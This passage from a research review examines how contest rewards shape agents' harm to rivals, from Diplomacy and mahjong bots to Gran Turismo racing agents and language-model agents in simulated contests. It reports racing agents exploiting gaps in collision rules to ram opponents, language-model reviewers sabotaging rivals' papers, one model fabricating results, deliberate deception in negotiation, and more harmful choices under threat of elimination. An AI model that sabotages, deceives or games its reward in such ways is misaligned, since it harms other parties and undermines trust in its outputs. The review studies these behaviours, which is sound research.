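Tribute tries to avoid this by making second place worth only slightly more than third. Each center the leader gains also takes a point from each of the other survivors, which gives them a common reason to attack the leader. After six months, Fogel reported in a second article that unlimited games had become about two game years longer. In the first round of one Chicago tournament, players shared first place in five of the seven games, including one with four joint leaders.

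Many of the players in Chicago said they were satisfied with a modest score because they only needed to finish in the top seven to reach the final. They also did not want to become a target in the second round. A rule meant to make players fight the leader therefore led some of them to agree to share first place. Shared first places were much rarer in tournaments where players could not talk to each other, which suggests that these agreements depended on negotiation. But the samples were small, and the tournaments differed in other ways.

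Organisers have still not agreed on a system. A participant in *Two Tier Scoring*, another online discussion, explains that draw-size scoring is impractical for face-to-face tournaments, because games end early and most would be five-way draws. The rules for the 2025 world championship, in the North American Diplomacy Federation's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), combine several approaches. Players get 10 points for each center, a sole leader gets a bonus, and the survivors divide 60 points. Italy would have scored 65 in the example, but only 20 if someone had won outright, so even a small survivor had good reason to prevent a win. The federation's *LV WDC2027 bid* (2025), to host the 2027 championship, proposes C-Diplo.

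Most of this evidence comes from enthusiasts describing games they have played or organised, and Fogel was assessing his own system. Still, people who disagree about which system is best largely agree about what each one encourages. Under all of these systems, players have to take centers from rivals to win, so they harm each other whatever the scoring. The scoring affects whom they attack, when they break an alliance and whether they finish off a weak player.

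### The rewards behind Diplomacy programs

The best-known Diplomacy programs did not learn from rank rewards. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) describes a program that plays without exchanging messages and learned from the average of two rewards. The first added a point for each center the program gained and subtracted a point for each center it lost. The second gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided them in proportion to the number of centers each player held. Unless someone wins outright, this average is close to a score reward.

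Most later research used sum of squares, including *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) and *DipLLM* (2025), which evaluates a program based on a language model. The 2020 paper made an exception only for anonymous games in which a human host chose the scoring. *Richelieu* (2024) evaluates another language-model program with something closer to rank scoring. An outright winner gets 93 points and everyone else gets 1, while the leader in a draw gets 37.

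Under sum of squares, a player's reward depends on the size of every rival as well as its own. This makes it closer to a relative-score reward than to a rank reward, although it gives players more reason to attack large rivals than small ones. These programs are therefore not evidence of how an agent trained purely on its final place would play Diplomacy. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) points out that draw-size scoring and sum of squares are both zero-sum. It considers an alternative in which the game ends after a fixed number of turns and each player receives the square root of their number of centers, so the total reward is no longer fixed.

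The programs do show how much harder learning is with more than two players. DORA, the program in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, learned without records of human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it plays poorly with agents other than itself. A program that trains only with copies of itself can adapt to partners that play the way it does, which puts it at a disadvantage when it needs help from other agents.

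*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a program that looks for strong moves but is penalized for departing too far from a model that imitates human players. It predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better. This made its play more compatible with other people's, but it relied on habits learned from human games. In 2020, Hughes and colleagues described learning to form lasting, adaptable alliances without human data as an open problem, and this method does not solve it.

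## What have agents trained in free-for-all games learned to do to their rivals?

A poker tournament is a free-for-all with a rank reward. Players start with equal stacks of chips and drop out when they lose them all, and those who last longer win larger prizes. Chips have no fixed cash value, so a player deciding whether to risk some needs to know how much a stack is worth in prize money.

Most players estimate this with the Independent Chip Model, which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of all the chips. For second place, the model removes the winner's chips and applies the same rule to the remaining players, and it repeats this for each lower place. *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (Inariba, 2026) describes it as the standard model in programs that calculate tournament strategy.

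Suppose three players have equal chips and the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. Each player's expected prize is 33.3. If two of them bet all their chips against each other at even odds, the winner ends up with two-thirds of the chips and an expected prize of 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = 43.3, while the loser gets 20. The average is 31.7, so the bet lowers each bettor's expected prize by 1.7. The third player can no longer finish last, and their expected prize rises to 36.7.

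The table compares this with a single prize of 100 and with a last-place penalty, where the top two get 50 each. The last column shows the chance of winning a player needs for the bet to be worth taking.

| Prizes | Winner of the bet | Loser | Average of the two | Bystander | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 43.3 | 20 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 57% |
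| 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 67% |

With a single prize, the two players who fight lose nothing on average, and the bystander gains nothing. With a last-place penalty, each fighter loses a quarter of their position's value.

Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, explains the cost by splitting the prizes into layers. Prizes of 50, 30 and 20 are the same as 20 for everyone, another 10 for each of the top two, and another 20 for the winner. The bet changes the two players' average winnings only through the 10 for finishing in the top two, since everyone still gets the 20 and the pair's average chance of finishing first stays the same. Before the bet, each of the three players has a two-thirds chance of getting the 10, worth 6.7. Afterwards, the bystander and the winner of the bet are certain to get it and the loser gets none of it, so the two who bet receive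 5 each on average and the bystander receives 10.

Gilbert proves that under this model any fair bet between two players lowers both players' expected prizes and raises everyone else's, unless all the places below first pay the same. The result does not always hold when three or more players bet against each other. In one example, four players compete for three equal prizes, and a bet among three of them slightly lowers the fourth player's expected prize.

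Graded prizes encourage players to avoid each other. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) describes good tournament play as cautious and passive, "letting others clash while staying out of trouble".

A player with a big lead has less reason to be cautious. Suppose the prizes are still 50, 30 and 20, but one player has 60% of the chips and the other two have 20% each. If the leader and one of the others each bet 20% of the chips on an even chance, the bet lowers the leader's expected prize by 0.2 and the other player's by 1.7. The leader needs a 52% chance of winning to break even, and the other player needs 61%, because only the other player can be eliminated. The leader can therefore bet aggressively and make players with fewer chips give up hands they would probably have won.

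Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, point out that the chip model does not account for this threat of elimination or for seat position. They studied a three-player tournament in which players could only bet everything or fold, with prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. A strategy based on values calculated from the tournament itself earned on average $214 more per hand than one based on the chip model. About 61% of the gain came from accounting for seat position, so only part of the gain could reflect the pressure that large stacks put on small ones.

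Kim found a similar error in real results. At 1,504 tables of up to ten players, the quarter of players with the most chips won more than the model predicted, by about 0.6% of the prize money, and the quarter with the fewest won less than predicted, by about 0.4%. Players with large stacks may do better because they can threaten players with small ones, but skill could also explain the difference, since good players tend to have more chips.

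### Suphx and the defense of a place

Suphx, the 2020 mahjong program, learned to play for its final place among four players. A game has many rounds but only one final result, which does not show which rounds the program played well. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on records of top human players to predict a player's final reward from the rounds completed so far. Suphx's reward for each round was the change in this prediction. Suphx could lose points in a round and still earn a positive reward if the round's outcome made its place in the game safer.

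In mahjong, players score by taking points from each other. The first to complete a hand wins the round. If the winner drew the final tile, all three opponents lose points, but if an opponent discarded it, only that opponent does. A player can therefore protect itself by discarding tiles that nobody else is likely to need.

In games on the Tenhou platform, Suphx's discards gave an opponent a winning hand in 10.06% of rounds, compared with 11.42% for NAGA and 12.16% for Bakuuchi, two earlier programs. Suphx won 22.83% of rounds, about the same as NAGA (22.69%) and Bakuuchi (23.07%). These figures suggest that Suphx finished higher mainly because it lost less, although they do not show how many points it took in each win. Tenhou's heavy penalty for fourth place encourages defensive play, but the earlier programs also differed from Suphx in many other ways, including their training.

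Suphx could also take risks when it was behind. In one test, an experimental version was last in the final round and needed more than 12,000 points to move up. It gave up a hand that would have won easily but scored too little, and tried for a less likely hand that would score enough. This version adjusted its strategy during each round by simulating how the rest of the round might go. The version on Tenhou did not do this because the simulations took too long.

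Li and colleagues did not measure harm to rivals. They report how often Suphx won, but not whether it took its points from the leader, the player just ahead of it or the player in last place. Suphx also had little choice of whom to take points from, because the researchers wrote a fixed rule that made it declare almost every winning hand. It usually could not let a weak player's discard go by and wait for one from the leader, as a person playing for rank might.

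### Collisions in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a racing program that Sony AI developed for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes races between four copies of the program and four of the world's best human players. The teams scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to eighth place, with double points in the last race.

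The rewards used in training did not depend on place. GT Sophy earned reward for each meter of progress around the track and lost some for leaving the track, hitting a wall or skidding. With only these rewards, it would learn to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance, because overtaking risked a crash. The researchers therefore added a passing bonus. For each nearby opponent, let *d* be the distance in meters by which that car is ahead, which is negative if it is behind. The bonus is proportional to

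*d* before − *d* after

The bonus applies only to cars up to 40 meters ahead or 20 meters behind. If a car 10 meters ahead slows down and ends up 20 meters behind, GT Sophy gains 30 meters' worth of bonus. If GT Sophy loses ground, the bonus becomes a penalty of the same size.

This reward resembles a relative-score reward but counts only nearby cars. The agent gets the same bonus for closing on a rival whether the agent speeds up or the rival slows down, so forcing another car off the track can increase its reward. But when the agent speeds up, it also makes more progress and gains on every nearby car at once. Ramming makes sense mainly because it takes little effort. Wurman and colleagues note that even a small bump at the wrong moment can make a driver lose control. Once a rival is more than 20 meters behind, slowing it further adds no reward.

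Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agents behaved under different versions of the collision penalties that researchers added to prevent ramming.

| Collisions penalized in training | How the agents drove |
|---|---|
| Any collision, in the first tests | Sometimes braked too early near opponents or let them through |
| Any collision, with very large penalties | Pulled over, waited for the others to pass and drove on alone |
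| Only collisions that appeared to be the agent's fault | Pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively |
| Any collision lightly, and serious ones more heavily | Raced competitively without disqualification |

The researchers had tried penalizing only collisions that were the agent's fault, so that other drivers could not bully it off the road. But racing officials judge fault case by case, and the team did not have enough labelled examples to train a program to do the same, so it wrote its own rules for assigning fault. Each set of rules had gaps that let the agents hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the first match in July 2021, drivers at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, warned that officials would disqualify these agents.

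In the final version, a small penalty for every collision closed the gaps. A second penalty applied when GT Sophy hit a car from behind, and it grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, a third penalty covered other collisions that were probably GT Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

The table does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the researchers were also improving the program's driving and changing its training opponents. Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties more directly by removing some or all of them from an otherwise finished system. The resulting agents raced on Sarthe in teams of four against copies of the finished GT Sophy. They were notably more aggressive, and both officials and test drivers judged them far too unsporting. This is good evidence that the penalties were reducing aggression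 that the other rewards encouraged or at least allowed.

A similar test varied the training opponents. Agents trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers caused many collisions, which Sony AI attributes to a lack of practice with varied opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to stay away from other cars and were less competitive. A high collision rate can therefore result from inexperience as well as from sabotage.

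In the July match, which the human drivers won by 86 points to 70, GT Sophy's agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty. GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In that match's final race, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. It had also learned to hinder rivals within the rules, by blocking them and by depriving a following car of its slipstream, the reduced air resistance behind another vehicle. People contributed to GT Sophy's restraint, because a committee and test drivers had chosen which trained versions would race, partly on the basis of collisions.

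According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the agents crashed into opponents on purpose in the test before the July match. The passing bonus is enough to explain the crashes as sabotage, because an agent gained reward when the car it hit fell back.

Later work suggests that good conduct in racing is still difficult to specify. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked a language model to write reward functions for an agent that should win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. The trained agents raced against the game's own drivers, starting last in a field of 20. Ma and colleagues limited how long an agent could spend touching other cars or off the track, basing the limits on the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

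All ten final agents stayed within the limits when a person commented on their driving after each round of training, but only three of ten did when a language model gave the comments. The limits covered illegal shortcuts as well as ramming, so the other seven may not have rammed opponents.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that drives mainly from camera images. On the Sarthe track, it usually beat a human champion but spent more time in contact with other cars. GT Sophy, which receives the exact positions of nearby cars, had less contact because it avoided more collisions at the first corner. Some of the camera-based agent's contact therefore came from poorer information about where the other cars were.

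### Last-survivor games

Pommerman is a small battle royale based on the video game Bomberman. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 grid and place bombs to clear walls and kill each other. *Pommerman* (2018) introduced the free-for-all version, which ends when at most one player is alive. In *Backplay* (2018), the learning agent received a reward of 1 for being the last survivor and −1 if it died or had not won after 800 steps. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) also used a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for any other result in games where four agents fought each other.

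This is a winner-take-all reward, but a fight can be much less attractive than in poker. A poker player who wins a bet takes the loser's chips and becomes more likely to win the tournament. Suppose instead that the survivor of a fight gains nothing from the loser. If *N* equal players are alive, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning. A player who starts a fight to the death, and survives it with probability *p*, then has a 1/(*N* − 1) chance against the remaining players. The fight is worthwhile only if

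*p*/(*N* − 1) > 1/*N*, or *p* > (*N* − 1)/*N*

| Players alive | Chance of surviving needed to justify a fight | A bystander's chance of winning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No bystander |
| 3 | 67% | 33% → 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% → 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% → 11% |

With three or more players, a last-survivor reward gives an agent a reason to let others fight first, which two-player training does not. This reasoning assumes that waiting is safe and that both fighters risk death. An agent that places a bomb where a rival cannot escape may face almost no risk, in which case it gains from the attack however many players are left. Many battle royale video games also let the survivor of a fight take the loser's equipment, which makes fighting more attractive.

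If every agent waited, no one would win, so designers have to discourage waiting. In *Backplay*, an agent still waiting at the time limit got the same −1 reward as one that had died.

Agents can also win without doing anything to their rivals. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) calls Pommerman's reward "deceptive" because players often win when opponents blow themselves up. Training then reinforces whatever the survivor was doing, even if it had no effect on the result. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020), which also used the free-for-all version, reduced the problem by blocking moves that would immediately kill the agent.

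*Skynet* (2019) describes a related difficulty in the team version. One agent may kill both opponents while its teammate stays out of the way, yet both receive the full reward for winning. Similarly, the winner of a free-for-all receives the same reward whether it kills all three rivals or hides while they kill one another.

These Pommerman studies evaluate agents by how often they win or survive, which does not show how many deaths an agent caused or which rivals it attacked. The studies occasionally describe how agents fought. The agent in *Backplay*, for example, learned to "throw" bombs, which no earlier competitor had done, including the program whose recorded games it trained on. This was a new way to attack, but it does not show that the agent attacked more often.

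Some designers reward kills directly. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) gave agents 1 point for each dead enemy and took away 1 for dying or for a tie, with smaller rewards for collecting items and placing bombs. *ROAR* (2026) introduces a test of AI models in multiplayer shooting games. In its competitive mode, an agent's reward is

0.75 × (opponents defeated ÷ total opponents) + 0.25 × (time survived ÷ length of match)

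In a game with four agents, one that hides until it is the last survivor gets 0.25, while one that defeats two opponents and dies halfway through gets 0.625. Most of the score in this reward comes from harming others, so an agent trained on it would have more reason to attack than one rewarded only for being the last survivor. Replacing a rank reward with a score reward can therefore increase harm.

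Training can produce either aggression or caution even in games without a third player. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for the two-player version of Generals.io, a strategy game about capturing territory. When rewarded only for the result, the agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could defend against. After the researchers added rewards during the game for having more land, troops and castles than the opponent, the agent took fewer unnecessary risks and beat the earlier version in about 72% of games.

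The added rewards were potential-based shaping, which changes what an agent learns first but not which strategy is best. The early aggression therefore resulted from how training went, and the reward for winning did not require it.

In *TABX* (2026), which simulates battles between two teams, a penalty of 1 for losing often made agents avoid combat. One likely reason is that most training methods value later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, so an agent that expects to lose gains by delaying the loss. To discourage this, the researchers counted a match as a loss for the team in training if it reached the time limit with both sides equally healthy.

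### Comparing rank and score rewards in the same game

The closest experiment to a direct comparison used two early versions of Suphx. Li and colleagues started both from the same network, which imitated human players, and trained each on 1.5 million games. One version's reward was the points it won or lost in each round, while the other's was the change in its predicted final reward, which depended on where it placed. Training changed only how each version chose discards.

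Li and colleagues then tested each version on a million games against three copies of a weaker program. The version trained for place performed better on Tenhou's measure of long-term strength. This measure is

(5 × first places + 2 × second places) ÷ fourth places − 2

It ignores the size of a player's score, so it favors a program trained for place.

In one example, the program had a large lead in the last round and a good chance of winning that round too. The version trained on points made a risky discard that brought it closer to a winning hand, while the version trained for place made a safe discard and kept first place. Here the rank reward made the program less likely to take points from its rivals, because more points could not improve its place. But Li and colleagues chose this single hand as an illustration, and they do not report how often the two versions differed in this way.

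Mahjong would not be an ideal test even with full records of who lost points to whom. Players win points from each other, so both versions had a reason to harm rivals. Huynh's Coup experiment also compared two rewards, but it did not measure harm to rivals.

Other recent work combines the two kinds of reward or measures only who wins. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes agents whose reward combines total race time with a bonus for winning. The researchers rank the agents with Elo ratings, which depend on whom an agent beats, not how. In *RLRF* (2025), a language-model agent learned from a search engine's rankings, then competed to have its document ranked first. It won five-agent contests more often than the 20% expected by chance, but win rates do not show whether an agent harmed its rivals.

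None of these studies compares rank and score rewards in the same game and also measures harm to rivals. The GT Sophy experiments come closest to measuring harm, since the researchers counted questionable collisions while changing the penalties, but they did not train a version on final place alone. Racing would be a good setting for this comparison because each car has both a time and a place. Researchers could train some agents to minimize their time and others to finish as high as possible, leave out collision penalties for both, and record which cars each agent hit. Repeating the experiment with two cars and with eight would show whether any difference depends on the number of rivals.

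## What do language-model agents do to rivals in contests of three or more?

Suphx, GT Sophy and the Pommerman programs learned how to treat rivals from the rewards they received over many games. A language model usually enters a contest without such practice and learns about it from a prompt, the written instructions that researchers give it at the start. The "reward" is only a sentence explaining what counts as winning. None of the studies below trained a model on the results of its contest, so they show how existing models react to being told about a reward. Models trained on that reward might behave differently.

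The results also depend on what else the researchers told the agents. Some researchers listed sabotage among the options, and some used games in which players have to attack each other. In other tests, the agents harmed rivals even though nobody had mentioned it.

### Sabotage as a listed option

Peer review becomes a contest when the people who judge papers also submit their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated machine-learning conferences. Some real conferences now limit how many papers an author may submit and choose reviewers partly by their past acceptances. In the version with language models, 50 agents each wrote and reviewed papers for 10 rounds. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the conference accepted the 27% of papers with the highest average scores. This rank reward treated every paper above the cutoff equally, so a reviewer could gain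 by giving a rival's paper a low score and pushing it below the cutoff, which freed a place.

Li and colleagues gave each reviewer an honest score for the paper and a list of the other scores it could report. Depending on the version, a reviewer could lower a rival's score by two levels, give an ally's paper the top score, or do both. A dishonest score carried a 1% risk of an audit, which led to a two-round suspension. Ten of the agents belonged to two five-member alliances, called rings. In the versions that allowed both kinds of dishonesty, the researchers told ring members to maximise the ring's acceptances and everyone else to maximise their own.

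They ran each version five times and tested two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Under one submission rule, every agent could submit three papers a round. Under the other, the limit ranged from one to five and rose with the agent's past scores. The table shows how often reviewers lowered a rival's score when they had the chance.

| Model | Submission limit | Goal of ring members | Reviewers outside rings | Ring members |
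|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Fixed | Ring's acceptances | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | Based on past scores | Ring's acceptances | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen | Fixed | Ring's acceptances | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen | Based on past scores | Ring's acceptances | 11% | 32% |
| DeepSeek | Fixed | Own acceptances | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen | Fixed | Own acceptances | 15% | 26% |

The difference between ring members and other reviewers appeared in both models but was much larger for DeepSeek. Reviewers outside the rings sabotaged about as often as reviewers in conferences without rings.

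Some of the extra sabotage made sense, given the ring's goal. When a reviewer pushes a paper below the cutoff, a rejected paper takes its place, and the reviewer cannot choose which one. If all 50 agents have equally many rejected papers, the place goes to one of the reviewer's own papers 1 time in 50 and to one of the ring's papers 1 time in 10. Harming one rival is less rewarding in a large contest because the benefit is diluted in this way, and belonging to a ring partly reverses the dilution.

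In the honest version of the simulation, an agent gets about 0.29 papers accepted per round, so it would lose about 0.58 acceptances in a two-round suspension. A 1% risk of suspension is therefore an expected loss of about 0.0058 acceptances. By this rough calculation, a low score is worth the risk to a reviewer acting alone only if it has at least a 29% chance of pushing an accepted paper out. If the reviewer counts the whole ring's acceptances, a 6% chance is enough.

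To find out whether the shared goal explained all the sabotage, Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. The gap in sabotage between members and other reviewers shrank to 44% of its original size for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A program that only calculated its payoffs sabotaged slightly less often as a ring member (14%) than as an outsider (17%). The language models therefore sabotaged more than their own payoffs rewarded. Li and colleagues attribute this to the bias toward one's own group that other researchers have found in language models.

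Another possible reason is that the members still knew they belonged to an alliance. DeepSeek members who were supposed to count only their own papers gave allies the top score in 95% of cases, although this did not directly help their own papers. They may have expected favors in return, or assumed that an alliance exists to help its members. Either belief could also have made them harsher toward everyone else.

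The models did not seem to follow the payoffs closely in other respects. Payoff-calculating agents in a larger simulation sabotaged in 61% of cases when a reviewer's future submission limit depended on past scores, compared with 10% when the limit was fixed. Outside the rings, DeepSeek's sabotage rate rose only from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's did not rise.

Authors outside the rings lost places to this sabotage, but its effect on the conference was less clear. In the larger simulation, sabotage made scores a worse guide to quality. But in DeepSeek's conferences with a fixed limit and no rings, the total value of accepted papers was 8.4% higher when the researchers allowed sabotage. DeepSeek authors also skipped fewer rounds when they could sabotage, which may explain the increase. Qwen did less sabotage than DeepSeek but cheated more as an author, fabricating results in more than half of its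 papers, compared with fewer than 1% of DeepSeek's.

In a two-player test, some models also gave up points to reduce another model's score. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose between options that each set their own points and another model's. One set of options was as follows.

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
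| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model maximizing only its own points would choose A, and one maximizing only its lead would choose D. After the model chose, the researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind and let it change its answer. They then showed it a choice that the other model had supposedly made and again let it change its answer.

Llama-4-Maverick moved toward options that hurt the other model, even when this lowered its own score. Mistral-Small-3.2 consistently cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as a rigid ethical strategy. But a model that gave some weight to its lead would also choose B, because it gives the chooser one point less than A and the other model six points less.

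The test had only two players, so it cannot distinguish spite from an attempt to win, especially since the researchers told the models who was ahead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but a model's description of its feelings is weak evidence of how it would treat a rival.

### Games that make players attack or eliminate each other

In a game of conquest, every player expects attacks, so how players treat their allies is more informative. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game based on the board game Risk. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can negotiate in private, send troops to support an opponent, attack their neighbors and break any agreement.

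The six models came from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Without special instructions to deceive, they sent a deceptive message in about 20% of their negotiations, judging by their written reasoning. They kept 70% of their agreements, compared with 65% for human players, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models were more generous, promising troops 38 times per 100 deals, compared with 6 for humans. From the same starting positions, humans won 41.5% of the time and the models 22.0%, though the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as the humans.

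O'Neill and colleagues then changed how one agent behaved in games against ordinary opponents.

| Change to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Could not negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that could not negotiate won only slightly more than half as often, which shows how much alliances matter in this game. The result for dealing with one opponent was not statistically significant.

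The last row shows that the reward encouraged more deception than the models used by default. When the researchers told an agent to deceive, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and it won more games. The original agents could therefore have won more often by lying more. Only the winner received a reward, so the reward gave them no reason to hold back. Their restraint probably came from their earlier training, and training a model to win this game might remove that restraint. However, the researchers changed only one agent at a time. If every player lied this often, players might stop trusting each other, and lying would then help them less.

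The game does not show whether agents gang up on the leader, because players cannot see the whole map or each other's objectives. Economists found that people had more difficulty targeting the leader when the standings were hidden, and agents in this game may have the same difficulty.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) compares 49 language models in a contest modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents with anonymous names talk in private, give speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner, the only player who scores, from the two who remain. This final vote shows how beaten players act as kingmakers, but the elimination votes do not show how willing agents are to harm a rival, because every agent has to vote against somebody.

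In 999 games, eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from the company that made them. The difference was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's models, it was 3.7 points and not statistically significant. The agents did not know which company had made each finalist, so they may have preferred arguments that resembled their own. Even a weak preference can decide the vote of a kingmaker who has nothing at stake.

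The eliminated players' vote also gives the remaining agents a reason not to betray others. Murphy notes that if an agent betrays players on its way to the final, they may vote against it. A battle royale does not have this risk because dead players cannot choose the winner.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, about three times the number expected by chance. The theory of winner-take-all contests suggests that players will concentrate their votes on the strongest rival, which should have made it hard for strong models to win. GPT-5.5's opponents may not have recognised how strong it was because it played under an anonymous name, or it may have been good at persuading them to vote for someone else.

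### Threats of elimination

Agents in a debate can compete even when they cannot directly damage each other's performance. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that a discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would get no benefits and be removed from the platform. The prompt also told the models to prioritize the task, and nothing in it suggested attacking the other participants.

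The researchers compared these debates with ordinary debates using the same four models. Another language model rated each answer for exaggerated claims about its own quality, inflammatory language, aggression toward opponents and flattery. The table shows the combined score, and a higher score means more of this behavior.

| Debate | Factual questions | Research proposals | Persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|---|
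| Ordinary, 4 agents | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Competitive, 4 agents | 0.19 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Competitive with fair judge, 4 agents | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Competitive, 10 agents | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Competitive with fair judge, 10 agents | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The competitive prompt had a large effect where there was no single correct answer, but the models mostly exaggerated the quality of their own work. Inflammatory language came next, followed by aggression, the only one of the four measures specifically about attacks on opponents. The T-shirt designers at Threadless similarly preferred promoting themselves to marking down their rivals.

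People who relied on the answers would have been worse off too. In the four-agent debates, the factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 for persuasive essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 for research proposals. On the factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%.

The fair judge commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and originality after every round. This reduced the competitive behavior and made the essays and research proposals more accurate. On the factual questions, however, the four agents were correct only 10% of the time with a judge, half as often as without one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made the agents agree too soon and discouraged guesses that might have led to the right answer.

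Agents flattered more and were less aggressive when a biased judge praised some of them and criticised others regardless of their work. In another version, the agents voted on which proposal was worst. They were less competitive than in debates without feedback, but they increasingly criticised opponents to protect themselves as rounds passed and the vote eliminated participants. These votes are the study's clearest evidence of agents harming rivals to survive.

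Ma and colleagues conclude that increasing the number of agents from 4 to 10 changed little, though scores were lower with 10 agents on all three tasks, by about 22% on the two open-ended ones. The larger group also contained six different models, some of them less competitive, so the number of agents may not have caused the drop. A test of group size would need the same mix of models in both groups. It would also need to measure attacks on individual rivals separately, since contest theory does not predict that self-promotion becomes less useful as more rivals join.

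The prompt combined the promise of a single winner with a threat to remove the loser, and the experiment does not show which mattered. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a threat of removal without any rivals. Its agents posted internet memes to earn karma, a score based on other users' votes. Some of the memes harmed outsiders, for instance by mocking a disability or making false claims about a public figure.

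In a matched test with three models, Sakib and colleagues varied one part of the instructions at a time. Telling agents to maximise karma aggressively did not increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. A rule that the agent could be eliminated for falling short raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the researchers stated it calmly. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points. Elimination depended on the agent's own karma, so the test involved no rank reward. Some of the behavior in the debates may likewise have been a reaction to the threat of removal rather than to the promise of a single winner.

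Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which ten models posted at the same time and could see a leaderboard. If several agents chose the same community in a round, each earned 30% less karma. An agent could therefore hurt a rival by posting in the same place, but it took the same penalty itself. The table compares each model's harmful choices in the tournament with those it made when playing alone, either without pressure or with instructions that included a threat of elimination.

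| Place | Model | Karma | Harmful, tournament | Harmful, alone | Harmful, alone under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 22% | 31% | 58% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50% | 38% | 55% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29% | 26% | 45% |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29% | 31% | 38% |
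| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 63% | 46% | 57% |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 46% | 38% | 45% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 88% | 79% | 90% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 92% | 72% | 85% |

The three least harmful agents took the top three places. This follows largely from the scoring. If a meme has a base value of *b* and the agent posts it in the right community, a harmless meme earns 6*b*. A harmful one has a 30% chance of removal and a penalty of 4*b*, so on average it earns

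0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*

Choosing a harmful meme therefore halves the expected karma when the base values are equal. The agents knew the chance of removal but not the formula, and many seem to have overestimated how much karma harmful memes would earn. The tournament shows that restraint wins when harm lowers expected karma, but not how these agents would behave if harming others improved their place.

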